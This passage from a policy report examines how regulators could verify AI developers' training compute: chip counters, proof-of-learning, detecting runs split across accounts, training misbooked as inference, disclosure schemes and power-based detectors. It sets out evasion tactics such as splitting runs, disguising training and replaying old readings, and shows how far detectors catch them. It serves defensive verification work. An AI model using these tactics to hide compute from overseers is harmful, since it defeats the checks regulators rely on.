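Counters on the chips provide more direct evidence. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how to estimate utilisation without the developer's training logs, using the clock speed and the activity of the units that do most of the arithmetic. For the example run, this estimate should be close to 40%, because those units are also active during repeated calculations.

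The developer could argue that its 25% leaves out recomputed activations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that recomputation can raise the chips' total well above the declared one, by 50% in its example. But under the parameter-based formula, recomputing every activation adds only a third, which would raise 25% to about 33%. The developer would need another explanation for the rest of the gap. This check is most useful when the data centre's host, rather than the developer, collects the readings.

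### Benchmark performance

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens should perform slightly better than the same model trained on 10.8 trillion. The extra tokens take 39% more compute, which lowers prediction error by about 5% in the formula behind Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule. That difference is several times the random variation they assume, so a verifier with results from the developer's smaller models might notice it.

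However, the formula assumes that the developer divides extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. Many developers deliberately overtrain, using far more data than is efficient for a model of that size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The example model has 150 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under a common rule of thumb for efficient training. At 150, extra tokens improve the model less, so a false token count is harder to detect.

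Better data causes even larger errors in compute estimates when a verifier compares different developers' models. Reflection AI compared Beam with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses about twice as many parameters per token, testing both before post-training. They scored almost the same on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, at 90.3% and 90.2%, but on the 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Beam scored 63.7% and DeepSeek's model 1.9%. Reflection AI attributes Beam's strength in mathematics to the emphasis on such subjects in its training. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that an estimate of compute could change greatly with the choice of benchmark. Performance is therefore more likely to expose a severalfold understatement than one of 28% or 37.5%.

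### Tying the training record to the model

A verifier could also test whether the reported training would produce the finished model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed doing this by re-running parts of the training between saved copies of the model, to catch people who claim training they did not do. A developer that underreports has instead done more training than it admits. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapts the idea to this case by testing whether the reported record is the original one.

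Suppose the developer of the example run saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps, or 1,000 copies in all. If its record covers only 720,000 steps, the recorded steps will fail to reproduce at least one copy from the one before it. Re-running training takes so much compute that a verifier could test only a few of the intervals between copies and might miss the gap. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines these re-runs with tests that take little enough compute to use on every interval, such as measuring how far the parameters moved from one copy to the next. An unusually large movement could reveal the missing steps.

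The evidence is stronger if the developer commits to its data and settings before training starts. The developer then cannot invent a shorter record that leads to the finished model, because the final parameters do not exist when it makes the commitment. Committing in advance is difficult for some reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its training data during training.

Storage is another obstacle. A full copy of the larger Apertus model takes up about 1.2 terabytes, mostly because it includes the information the software needs to continue training exactly as before. Xu and colleagues deleted this information from intermediate copies and kept it only at the boundaries between stages, so a verifier could not faithfully re-run training from the reduced copies. Scaled by model size, 1,000 full copies of the example model would take up about 1.7 petabytes.

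These methods also have not been proven to withstand determined fraud. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that false records could pass the original checks. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* claims that its combined tests catch every attack published by then, but it assumes that the verifier sees the full training record, including confidential data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists proof-of-learning and verifying training data as unsolved.

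Future chips could remove the need to rely on a developer's reported utilisation or token count. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording the operations that went into it. A verifier could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add up the operations. Similar receipts could set an upper limit on the amount of training data. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that, without further protection, the total would miss operations from an earlier or parallel job whose results entered the run as ordinary data.

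## Splitting one training run across accounts and companies

A developer can log every job accurately and still understate a training run by presenting its jobs as unrelated. To catch this, a verifier has to find the connection between the records. Banks have faced the same problem for decades, because some customers split cash deposits so that the deposits won't be reported to the government.

### The cash-reporting precedent

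US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. To stop customers from avoiding the report by making several smaller deposits, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a bank to add up one business day's transactions if it "has knowledge" that they are by or on behalf of the same person. The total includes deposits at any of the bank's domestic branches.

A customer who used two banks could still avoid the report, since neither bank would know about the deposit at the other. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a separate crime to structure transactions with one or more financial institutions to evade a report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. A prosecutor has to prove the intent to evade, but doesn't have to prove that any bank failed to add up the deposits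 it knew about.

Companies with a common owner are a harder case. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime agency, presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent even if one person owns them all. A bank can rebut that presumption if, for example, the companies share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays another's expenses. In FinCEN's example, two such companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, and the bank reports a total of $11,000.

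Compute is harder to add up than cash. A bank counts all of a person's cash deposits in a single day towards the $10,000 reporting threshold. Training jobs count towards a compute threshold only if they contributed to the same model, and a training run can last for months.

### Seferis and Fist's detection method

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud providers to detect split training runs. They make five assumptions:

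1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can establish who their customers are.
4. Providers may share key information about large jobs with each other or with a central regulator.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

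The last assumption sets the standard for success, which is to slow hidden training rather than make it impossible. If detection forces a developer to spread a run over three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider the result "effectively safe", because the state of the art will have moved on by then.

The first assumption is weaker for a split run than for a whole one. A provider with 2,000 chips could not host the example run, but it could host a fifth of it, so well over ten providers may need to cooperate. The fourth assumption is only partly true today, and Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because countries would have to coordinate.

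A developer could try to hide a training run in at least three ways. It can split the run into consecutive jobs, each continuing from the partly trained model the previous job produced. It can run the parts at the same time under different accounts, regularly exchanging model updates between them. Or it can disguise training as another kind of work, such as inference or a weather simulation.

The method first classifies each job by its total operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its servers. It labels a job "training" if all three reach set limits or if the customer declares that the job is training, and "potentially training" if only one or two reach their limits. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations far below the legal threshold, at 10^24 for a threshold of 10^26, because a large run could be split into many small jobs. They argue that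 customers can't evade these limits by disguising a job, since they can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs.

The next step takes one customer's identifier and examines every period in which that customer had jobs that might be training. It adds up the compute from jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up the compute from jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, then combines the two groups. If any total reaches the legal threshold, or any combined rate reaches the rate limit, the method marks the customer for inspection.

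### One customer or five

Suppose the developer of the example run splits it into five simultaneous jobs, each using 2,000 chips for the full 30 days. Seferis and Fist use a job's "theoretical" operations, which presumably means the number its chips could perform at their peak rate. Each rate limit below is the rate at which a customer would reach the corresponding legal threshold in three years.

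| | One of the five jobs | All five | Limit for the European threshold | Limit for the American threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations at peak | 5.2 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Operations per second at peak | 2 × 10^18 | 10^19 | About 10^17 | About 10^18 |

If all five jobs belong to one customer, the method adds them together because they exchange data. The total is 2.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the European threshold. This also works if the customer used five providers, as long as the providers report to the same regulator and use the same identifier for the customer.

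If the jobs belong to five customers with no known connection, the method never adds them up, because it examines one identifier at a time. Each customer's total is about half the European threshold. The rate limit would still mark all five for inspection, but the inspector would find only five of the many companies that ran a medium-sized job. Only evidence about who owns or directs the customers would show that the jobs were one run.

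### The cost of false alarms

The method depends heavily on the rate limit. A customer that stays below the limit cannot reach the threshold within three years, however many jobs it runs in a row, so adding up consecutive jobs catches almost nothing extra. Adding up simultaneous jobs helps only when each job is below the limit but their combined rate is above it.

The limit has to be very low to be this effective. For the American threshold, it is equivalent to about 1,060 of the example run's chips running at their peak rate, which would cost $1.5 million a month to rent at $2 per chip-hour. For the European threshold, it is equivalent to 106 chips, at about $150,000 a month. Many companies that will never train a frontier model could spend that much on AI.

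DeepSeek's published runs show that the limits would cover even relatively small ones. If DeepSeek had rented the 2,048 chips it used to train V3, it would have been at about twice the American rate limit, although V3 took only 3% of 10^26 FLOP. Renting the 512 chips it used to train R1, a job that cost $294,000, would have put it at five times the European limit.

Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs. They assume the false alarms will be tolerable because only a few companies can finance frontier training, but the rate limit applies to far smaller companies. If 500 customers exceeded it and five of them shared a hidden run, 99% of inspections would involve customers who had no part in that run. The true proportion is unknown because Seferis and Fist reason from assumptions rather than measuring an error rate on real or simulated jobs.

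Counting accumulated compute would produce fewer alarms for short jobs. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) would define the reporting threshold by total operations. As Ansari describes the proposal, providers would set warnings at fractions of a threshold. If the warning were set at half the European threshold and compute were calculated at the peak rate, each of the five customers would trigger it on day 29. R1's training would have reached only 5% of the threshold. But a company that served its customers on 160 chips all year would also trigger the warning.

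*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* also recommends monitoring below the threshold, partly to detect structuring. Such monitoring is most useful for choosing which customers to compare with each other. A warning about one customer is weak evidence, but five in the same week, triggered by jobs of the same size that started on the same day, would be worth investigating.

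### Data that passes between the jobs

Jobs in the same training run have to share results, and a provider can measure the traffic between them without reading it. The amount of traffic depends on whether the jobs run at the same time.

In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step. At two bytes per parameter, one set of updates for the example model is 200 gigabytes. Over the run's assumed million steps, each of the five jobs would send about 200 petabytes, far too much to move between data centres unnoticed. Seferis and Fist would limit data exchange to a few orders of magnitude less than ordinary training needs. A limit a thousand times lower would be 200 terabytes.

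Newer training methods exchange updates much less often. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced communication about 500-fold, but each job would still transfer 400 terabytes, twice the limit. They argue that this traffic would stand out because it would occur at regular intervals, and a normal training run exchanges no data with the outside world. The experiments were small, with four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters.

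Other research weakens these arguments. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that its developers trained over the internet in 2024, exchanging updates only every 38 minutes. At that interval, each job in the split example run would send about 230 terabytes in a month, barely above the limit. The paper also argues that the timing will probably not remain a reliable sign, and that detection will probably be difficult unless providers share information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that recent algorithms could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware, without a large data centre.

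Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if training needed almost no communication. A developer might, for example, train the parts of a mixture-of-experts model independently and combine them at the end. They say regulators might then need hardware attestation, which is still far from ready for this purpose.

Consecutive jobs already come close to that case, since only a saved copy of the model must pass from one job to the next. For the example model, a full copy is about 1.7 terabytes, so five consecutive jobs would need four transfers totaling less than 7 terabytes. That is too little to stand out in a month of traffic. But the last copy saved by one job contains the same parameters as the first copy loaded by the next, so a verifier who obtained both files could show that the second job continued the first, whatever names were on the accounts.

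### Checks on who the customers are

If network traffic doesn't link the jobs, the verifier has to look for links between the customers. Know-your-customer checks require a provider to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Seferis and Fist list identity data that providers can hold, and much of it corresponds to the signs that FinCEN tells banks to look for.

| Sign that companies are not independent | Matching record at a cloud provider |
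|---|---|
| The same employees work for both | Log-ins from the same devices or IP addresses |
| Both use the same address | Billing addresses |
| One pays the other's expenses | The card or bank account that pays the invoices |

Seferis and Fist write that providers are already required to collect such data. But a name and a credit card number don't verify who owns a company. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, US cloud providers have no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share that information with the government. CNAS thinks providers likely know something about their largest customers, but calls this awareness informal and insufficient. Under a rule like the one for cash, which depends on what the institution knows, a provider that never asked about ownership would not know which accounts to add together.

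To protect privacy, Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report customers to the regulator by identifier instead of by legal name, which would make a split training run harder to detect. If every provider used the same identifier for the same company, the regulator could add up that company's jobs. But it could not tell that two identifiers belonged to subsidiaries of one parent unless someone had checked the ownership and recorded the connection. The regulator could keep customers anonymous to each other and still require providers to report each customer's ultimate owner.

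A cloud provider that sells through resellers may be the only one able to see that two customers are connected. A money-transfer business was in a similar position in a case that an inquirer put to FinCEN. A customer gave cash to two of its agents on the same day, and neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the business knew about both. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* describes a proposed US rule that would have required cloud providers to run customer identification programmes and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

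In June 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, gave customer checks a larger role in a game-theory study, which analysed how each side would act if it anticipated the other's choices. According to Ansari's summary, RAND regards these checks as independent of any compute threshold, because their value lies in what they reveal about a customer's identity and intentions. In Seferis and Fist's method, the check only supplies an identifier, and detection relies on the limits on compute. RAND's emphasis suits the five-customer case better, because the compute records in that case show nothing unusual until someone connects the owners.

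The two studies also use different measures to detect AI work. RAND suggests measuring the share of a job's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This share is high in AI work, but unrelated activity on the same chips would lower it. Seferis and Fist measure total operations, which unrelated activity could only raise. Their measure is therefore harder to distort, although it reveals less about what the job was.

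Ansari is more cautious than Seferis and Fist about both kinds of measurement. He finds that nobody has systematically tested workload classification against customers who try to evade it, and that its accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across providers. He also notes that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among others, including providers in other countries.

### Affiliates, contractors and joint ventures

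The AI laws count training compute per model, not per account or company. If five subsidiaries each carry out a fifth of the example run, the result is still one model trained with 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, by the hardware-based estimate. Splitting the run can hide the total from a verifier, but it doesn't lower the legal total. The laws are less clear about which company has to report it.

The EU AI Act counts a company as a model's provider if it has the model developed for it and places it on the market under its own name, so a client cannot exclude the compute its contractor used. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a jointly developed model is usually the consortium or its coordinator, depending on the facts.

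The rules are harder to apply to companies that claim to be independent. Suppose five companies train the example model one after another, each adding 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP and passing the model on. The fifth takes the total past 10^25 FLOP but adds only a quarter of the compute used before it. If the Commission treated this as modifying someone else's model, the fifth company would be below the one-third threshold for becoming the provider. The outcome would then depend on whether the companies really were independent. A contract committing all five to the same design, or payments from a common parent, would show that they were working for one developer, which would have to count all the compute.

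The American definitions leave more room for argument. New York's test depends on how much compute a company has used or intends to use, so if five affiliates split a run ten times the size of the example, each could claim to have used only 2.1 × 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold, but its definition of a frontier developer has no similar rule for compute. A regulator could reply that affiliates carrying out a common plan are a single developer. That seems the more sensible reading, but a rule that explicitly added up affiliates' compute would avoid the dispute.

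None of the four laws appears to contain a separate offence of splitting a training run to avoid a threshold. Such an offence would be useful mainly where no provider knew enough to add up the jobs, just as a bank may not know about a customer's cash deposits at another bank. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company intended to avoid the threshold, which would protect companies that use several providers for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips at any one of them. The evidence might be an internal plan that set the size of each job based on the threshold, or messages explaining why the contracts had to be in different names.

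## Booking training as research, evaluation or inference

A developer can make a training run look smaller by falsely recording some of its chip-hours as research, evaluation or inference, even if the whole run stays on one cluster under the developer's own name. To disprove that label, a verifier needs evidence of what the chips were doing or what happened to their output.

### How chip-hours get their labels

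On a shared cluster, whoever starts a job normally names a project or budget, and the scheduler charges the job's chip-hours to it. Finance staff later group the projects into categories such as training, research and serving customers. They do this to control costs, and a rough label chosen at the start is enough for that. But whether compute counts towards a threshold depends mostly on what it contributed to the finished model, which may not be clear until months later.

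Suppose the developer of the example run abandons an earlier, failed attempt after five days. If it then starts from scratch, the staff may use what they learned, but none of the 1.2 million chip-hours went into training the finished model, and the European guidelines let the developer leave them out. If it instead continues from a copy of the model saved on the fourth day, the 960,000 chip-hours used up to that point helped produce the finished model. The accounts could list an abandoned run in either case, and only the saved files would show whether the new attempt began with the old parameters.

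Experiments can change category in the same way. An engineer trains a small model to test an idea, and another team later uses its weights as the starting point for a product. The research label was correct when the engineer chose it, but the later use makes it wrong, and finance staff have little reason to reopen a closed project to correct it.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates itself. Chips generating these answers do much the same work as chips serving customers, so an engineer could book them to inference in good faith, although the European total should include them. They also tend to run at lower utilisation than chips used for pre-training. Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. An hour of misbooked reinforcement learning therefore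 usually removes fewer operations from the total than an hour of misbooked pre-training.

Compute used to serve customers is harder to classify. A developer might run a model to answer a customer's question in March, then train a new model on the transcript in June. On a plain reading, the European rule on synthetic data could cover the compute used for that answer, but the developer would have used it anyway to serve the customer.

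Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, meant to reduce gaming without discouraging companies from guarding against risk. The second aim matters here because a rule that counted every evaluation would give developers a reason to test their models less.

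### How laboratories divide their compute

In the best-known estimate, which draws on press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was "amortized", or spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and that a verifier who took the $1 billion as that year's purchases would miss half of them.

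OpenAI hasn't explained how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two into a single research and development (R&D) figure of about $5 billion. By this estimate, R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending and inference 26%. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million. The estimates are rough because they rely on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of that year. The estimates also presumably exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

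In March 2026, Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

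MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain. One video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated training spending, and leaving out that model's family would cut the share to about 12%. Z.ai's spending figure includes only fees paid to outside compute providers. Denain and Wu also point out that their estimates are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

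Even so, research budgets are large enough to hide a training run in. The example run's $14.4 million is about 10% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending but 0.3% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's compute budget has since grown, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A verifier who saw only a large developer's yearly totals would not notice a misbooked run of this size, and would need records of individual jobs to find it.

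### Compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI, proposed that companies regularly publish compute allocation disclosures, which state how a company's chip-hours divide among training, research, serving customers and other uses. The group's main purpose is to slow AI development rather than to check compute thresholds. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research needs verified disclosures, because a company could otherwise break the limit using compute that nobody monitors.

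A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) published a more detailed design in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company would log the chip-hours, chip type and time of every job, along with details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What it processed | Links to other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
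| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference for the company's own use | An internal access key | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether the output feeds into training, and research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | The job's owner | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | The work it monitors |

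The log would omit transcripts when the customer has an agreement that the company won't keep its data. The links between log entries are the most useful part for detecting training booked as inference. If a reinforcement learning job used a billion tokens of the model's answers, the entries for the inference that produced them should link to that job, and a verifier could follow the link from either end.

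The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as NVIDIA H100-equivalent hours, and estimate how much of its compute was idle. AI systems and human reviewers would divide the rest into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training, and any internal inference that supports these.

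The paper acknowledges that the boundary has many edge cases, and its sample log contains an entry that looks like one. The entry records 12,400 chip-hours as R&D for a program called "evals.py", which suggests an evaluation, but the dataset is called "rl-envs-v2", which suggests practice environments for reinforcement learning. The classifier would have to determine whether the job only measured a model or also helped to train it.

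In Dean and Larsen's invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of the company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. Other research and the classifiers that detect misuse take 4% each, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% went to customer traffic that the company later trained on, which Dean and Larsen add to capabilities for a total of 66%. This split is fairly close to OpenAI's in 2024. In their second example, the company has shifted compute away from research, so the capabilities share falls to 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

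The company might publish the split every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If the company had misclassified 10% of the compute in that group, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If it had misclassified 1%, the chance would be only 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the misclassification from the company's own description. Training booked to serving customers would probably not appear in the sample.

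Lifland says an auditor has to confirm that the company used its visible compute as claimed and that it has no hidden compute. Booking training to the wrong category defeats only the first check, while hiding or borrowing chips defeats the second.

### How accurate a disclosure could be

Dean and Larsen consider this basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown in AI research, because a real limit would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. That figure is a forecast, since the scheme is still a proposal. In a version posted on the group's blog the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published relatively quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". Lifland rates his confidence in the wider argument as medium.

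Disagreement over how to classify work could use up much of that 6% even if nobody cheats. If two honest auditors disagreed about half of the other research in the example, their results would differ by two percentage points, a third of the total allowance. Dean and Larsen list the use of outside compute and the misclassification of capabilities research among the attacks that worry them most, and they note that both can happen without explicit deception.

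A measurement with an error of 6% could still confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but the error would matter more under a tight cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year. If the error were six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap would allow.

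The error is far too large for checking a compute threshold. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, the error would come to $3 billion of OpenAI's planned spending in 2026, enough for about 200 runs the size of the example. Even in 2024 it would have been about $400 million, not much less than OpenAI spent on all its final training runs. Auditors could still use the log behind the disclosure to examine a single run, but the published percentages would help little.

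Other writers doubt that the technology is close to ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three conditions, any one of which would make its author confident in checks that chips are doing only inference: proof of what the chips did that accounts for more than 95% of their computation, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or recomputing enough output to leave almost no room for hidden messages. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them. A 6% error would narrowly miss the first condition, though that condition concerns covert training and Dean and Larsen's figure concerns a company's whole allocation. In December, David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, also judged that the technical tools weren't ready to deploy, though he describes himself as a non-expert.

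A verifier can depend less on the company's own labels by checking the underlying evidence at random. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the developer commits in advance to records of its workloads but keeps the records. The verifier later chooses some of them, and the developer enters these into a secure computer that reveals only the answers both sides have agreed on. Devices on the network, repeated calculations and physical monitoring would make false records harder to pass off as real. A developer that had labelled training as inference would have to falsify its records before it knew which ones the verifier would choose.

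Proposals also differ on whether the law should require such reports. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for companies to publish more about how they automate AI research but advises against a legal mandate for most of that information. Fist, Khan and colleagues worry more generally that governments could implement AI regulation badly. Their caution is reasonable, but a company that faces no penalty for a false breakdown has less reason to check its labels carefully.

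### Telling training from inference by measurement

A verifier could also try to recognise training from how chips behave. During inference, a chip only makes predictions, while during training it also adjusts the model's parameters. In 2026, researchers tested three ways of measuring this difference and tried to defeat their own detectors by disguising training as something else.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine once-per-second readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated a meter for a whole site.

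| Measurement | Tested on | Result without disguise | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chip | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Current into the chip | 930 recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Power of the whole site | Simulation | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | As low as 27% in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |

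The detection rates for disguised training are harder to interpret than the others, because they depend on which disguises the researchers thought of. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the detector after each. They then left out one family at a time, trained the detector on the rest, and tested it on the missing one. The detector caught 95% of runs on average for disguises designed without access to it, and 92% when disguises designed with access were included. But detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families. The detector also falsely flagged about 3% of ordinary work that wasn't training.

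Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took ten million readings a second for five seconds. Training stood out mainly because the chip briefly draws less power while it updates the parameters. They tried four ways of disguising training and detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when the detector had not been trained on that disguise. The fourth, which hid small updates among ordinary inference, was the hardest to detect. Adding a rule based on the brief drop in power raised its detection rate from 48–88% to at least 98%, but they had designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it might work less well against a new one.

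Both studies tested only a small sample of the chips a developer might use. Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight chips, and detectors trained on consumer chips often performed poorly on data-centre chips. Gargiulo and Kulp measured one H200 running models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each of their training recordings included at least one complete update, as would recordings of the example run, which has an update every 2.6 seconds. A newer dataset, used in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, includes training episodes hidden inside declared serving, which is closer to what a developer falsifying its records would have to do.

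Disguising training also uses a lot of compute. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, it slowed training by 28–69%. If the same penalties applied to the example run, it would take 42 to 98 days instead of 30 and use 10 to 23 million chip-hours. The developer would then have more chip-hours to explain in its books. In the simulated data centre, only one of eight disguises evaded the meter. That disguise didn't slow the chips, but in small training experiments it took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. If the same increase applied to the example run, the true total would rise from 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP to between 2.0 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25.

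Who controls the readings matters as much as how accurate they are. A cloud customer that disguises its training can't change what the provider's monitoring software reports, but a developer that owns its chips could replay old readings taken during genuine inference. Rahman and Tajdari's results for such an owner assume that the chips prevent this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests attestation, which would let a verifier confirm that each measurement came from the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids the problem because the verifier would own it, but someone would have to install it and probably guard it on site.

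Even a detector that perfectly distinguished training from inference couldn't verify everything in a developer's compute accounts. It would correctly classify generating answers during reinforcement learning as inference, although that compute counts as training. It also couldn't distinguish research on more capable models from research on safer ones, since both involve training. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable as companies put more compute into inference and the two grow more alike. A measurement therefore works best as a test of a specific claim, such as that a group of chips was used only to serve customers in March.

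### When 30% of the example run is booked to inference

Suppose the developer of the example run books 30% of the run's chip-hours, or 2.16 million, to serving customers. It reports 5.04 million chip-hours of training, which lowers the hardware-based figure from 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP to 7.3 × 10^24. The cloud and electricity bills still match, because the total number of chip-hours hasn't changed. The developer would also have to understate the token count to bring the parameter-based figure down to match.

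If the 2.16 million chip-hours had really gone to customers, they should have processed about 3.9 trillion tokens at 10% utilisation. The example model needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it reads or writes, so at that utilisation a chip could process 1.8 million tokens an hour. The true total could be very different, because utilisation in inference varies so much. Denain and Wu's range of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, would give 1.9 to 7.8 trillion. Their appendix uses 1–10% instead, and at 1% the total would be only 0.4 trillion.

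If the misbooked hours had really gone to inference for customers, those customers should also have paid for the service. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about $3.7 billion, or $2.06 for every dollar it spent on inference. The misbooked hours cost $4.3 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the expected revenue at the same ratio is about $8.9 million.

How visible the gap is depends on how much genuine inference the developer does. The following comparison assumes the developer also served customers on other chips in the same month, at 1.8 million tokens and $4.11 of revenue per chip-hour.

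| | Small service | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine inference | 1 million chip-hours | 20 million chip-hours |
| Inference in the books | 3.16 million chip-hours | 22.16 million chip-hours |
| Tokens served | 1.8 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Tokens per booked chip-hour | 570,000 | 1.62 million |
| Revenue | $4.1 million | $82 million |
| Revenue per booked chip-hour | $1.30 | $3.71 |

For the small service, both ratios fall by 68%, which should be obvious from a comparison with the previous month. For the large one, they fall by about 10%, which a price cut or a new free version could easily explain. A verifier would do better to compare tokens with chip-hours separately for each model and group of chips, because the misbooked hours would have almost no matching requests.

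The developer might reply that it kept the chips ready for a surge in demand. That would explain the missing tokens, but not the power the chips used. In the example run, all 10,000 chips work through each step together, so the 3,000 that the developer booked as inference would show the same 2.6-second rhythm as the rest. Rahman and Tajdari's detector, at its ordinary false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about 90 of the 3,000 if they had been serving customers. It would flag nearly all of them if they had been training without disguise, and about 1,300 even at its 43% detection rate for the hardest disguise. These counts assume that the detector's errors on different chips are independent. The detector could misclassify all the chips running the same job in the same way, so the verifier should repeat the test on other days.

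Network traffic would give another indication. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests taking measurements from network switches as well as chips. At four bytes each, 3.9 trillion tokens would amount to about 16 terabytes in the month. A group of chips in the training run, sending 200 gigabytes of updates per step, would send that much in 80 steps, or about three and a half minutes.

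The company could avoid the comparison with revenue by booking the hours to inference for its own use, because employees don't pay. It would still have to account for the tokens. If it had 5,000 employees, 3.9 trillion tokens would be about 26 million per person per day. Staff who run many AI agents at once might use that many, so the verifier would need the internal access keys and records of the agents' output to check whether the work had taken place.

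## Training in foreign or borrowed data centres

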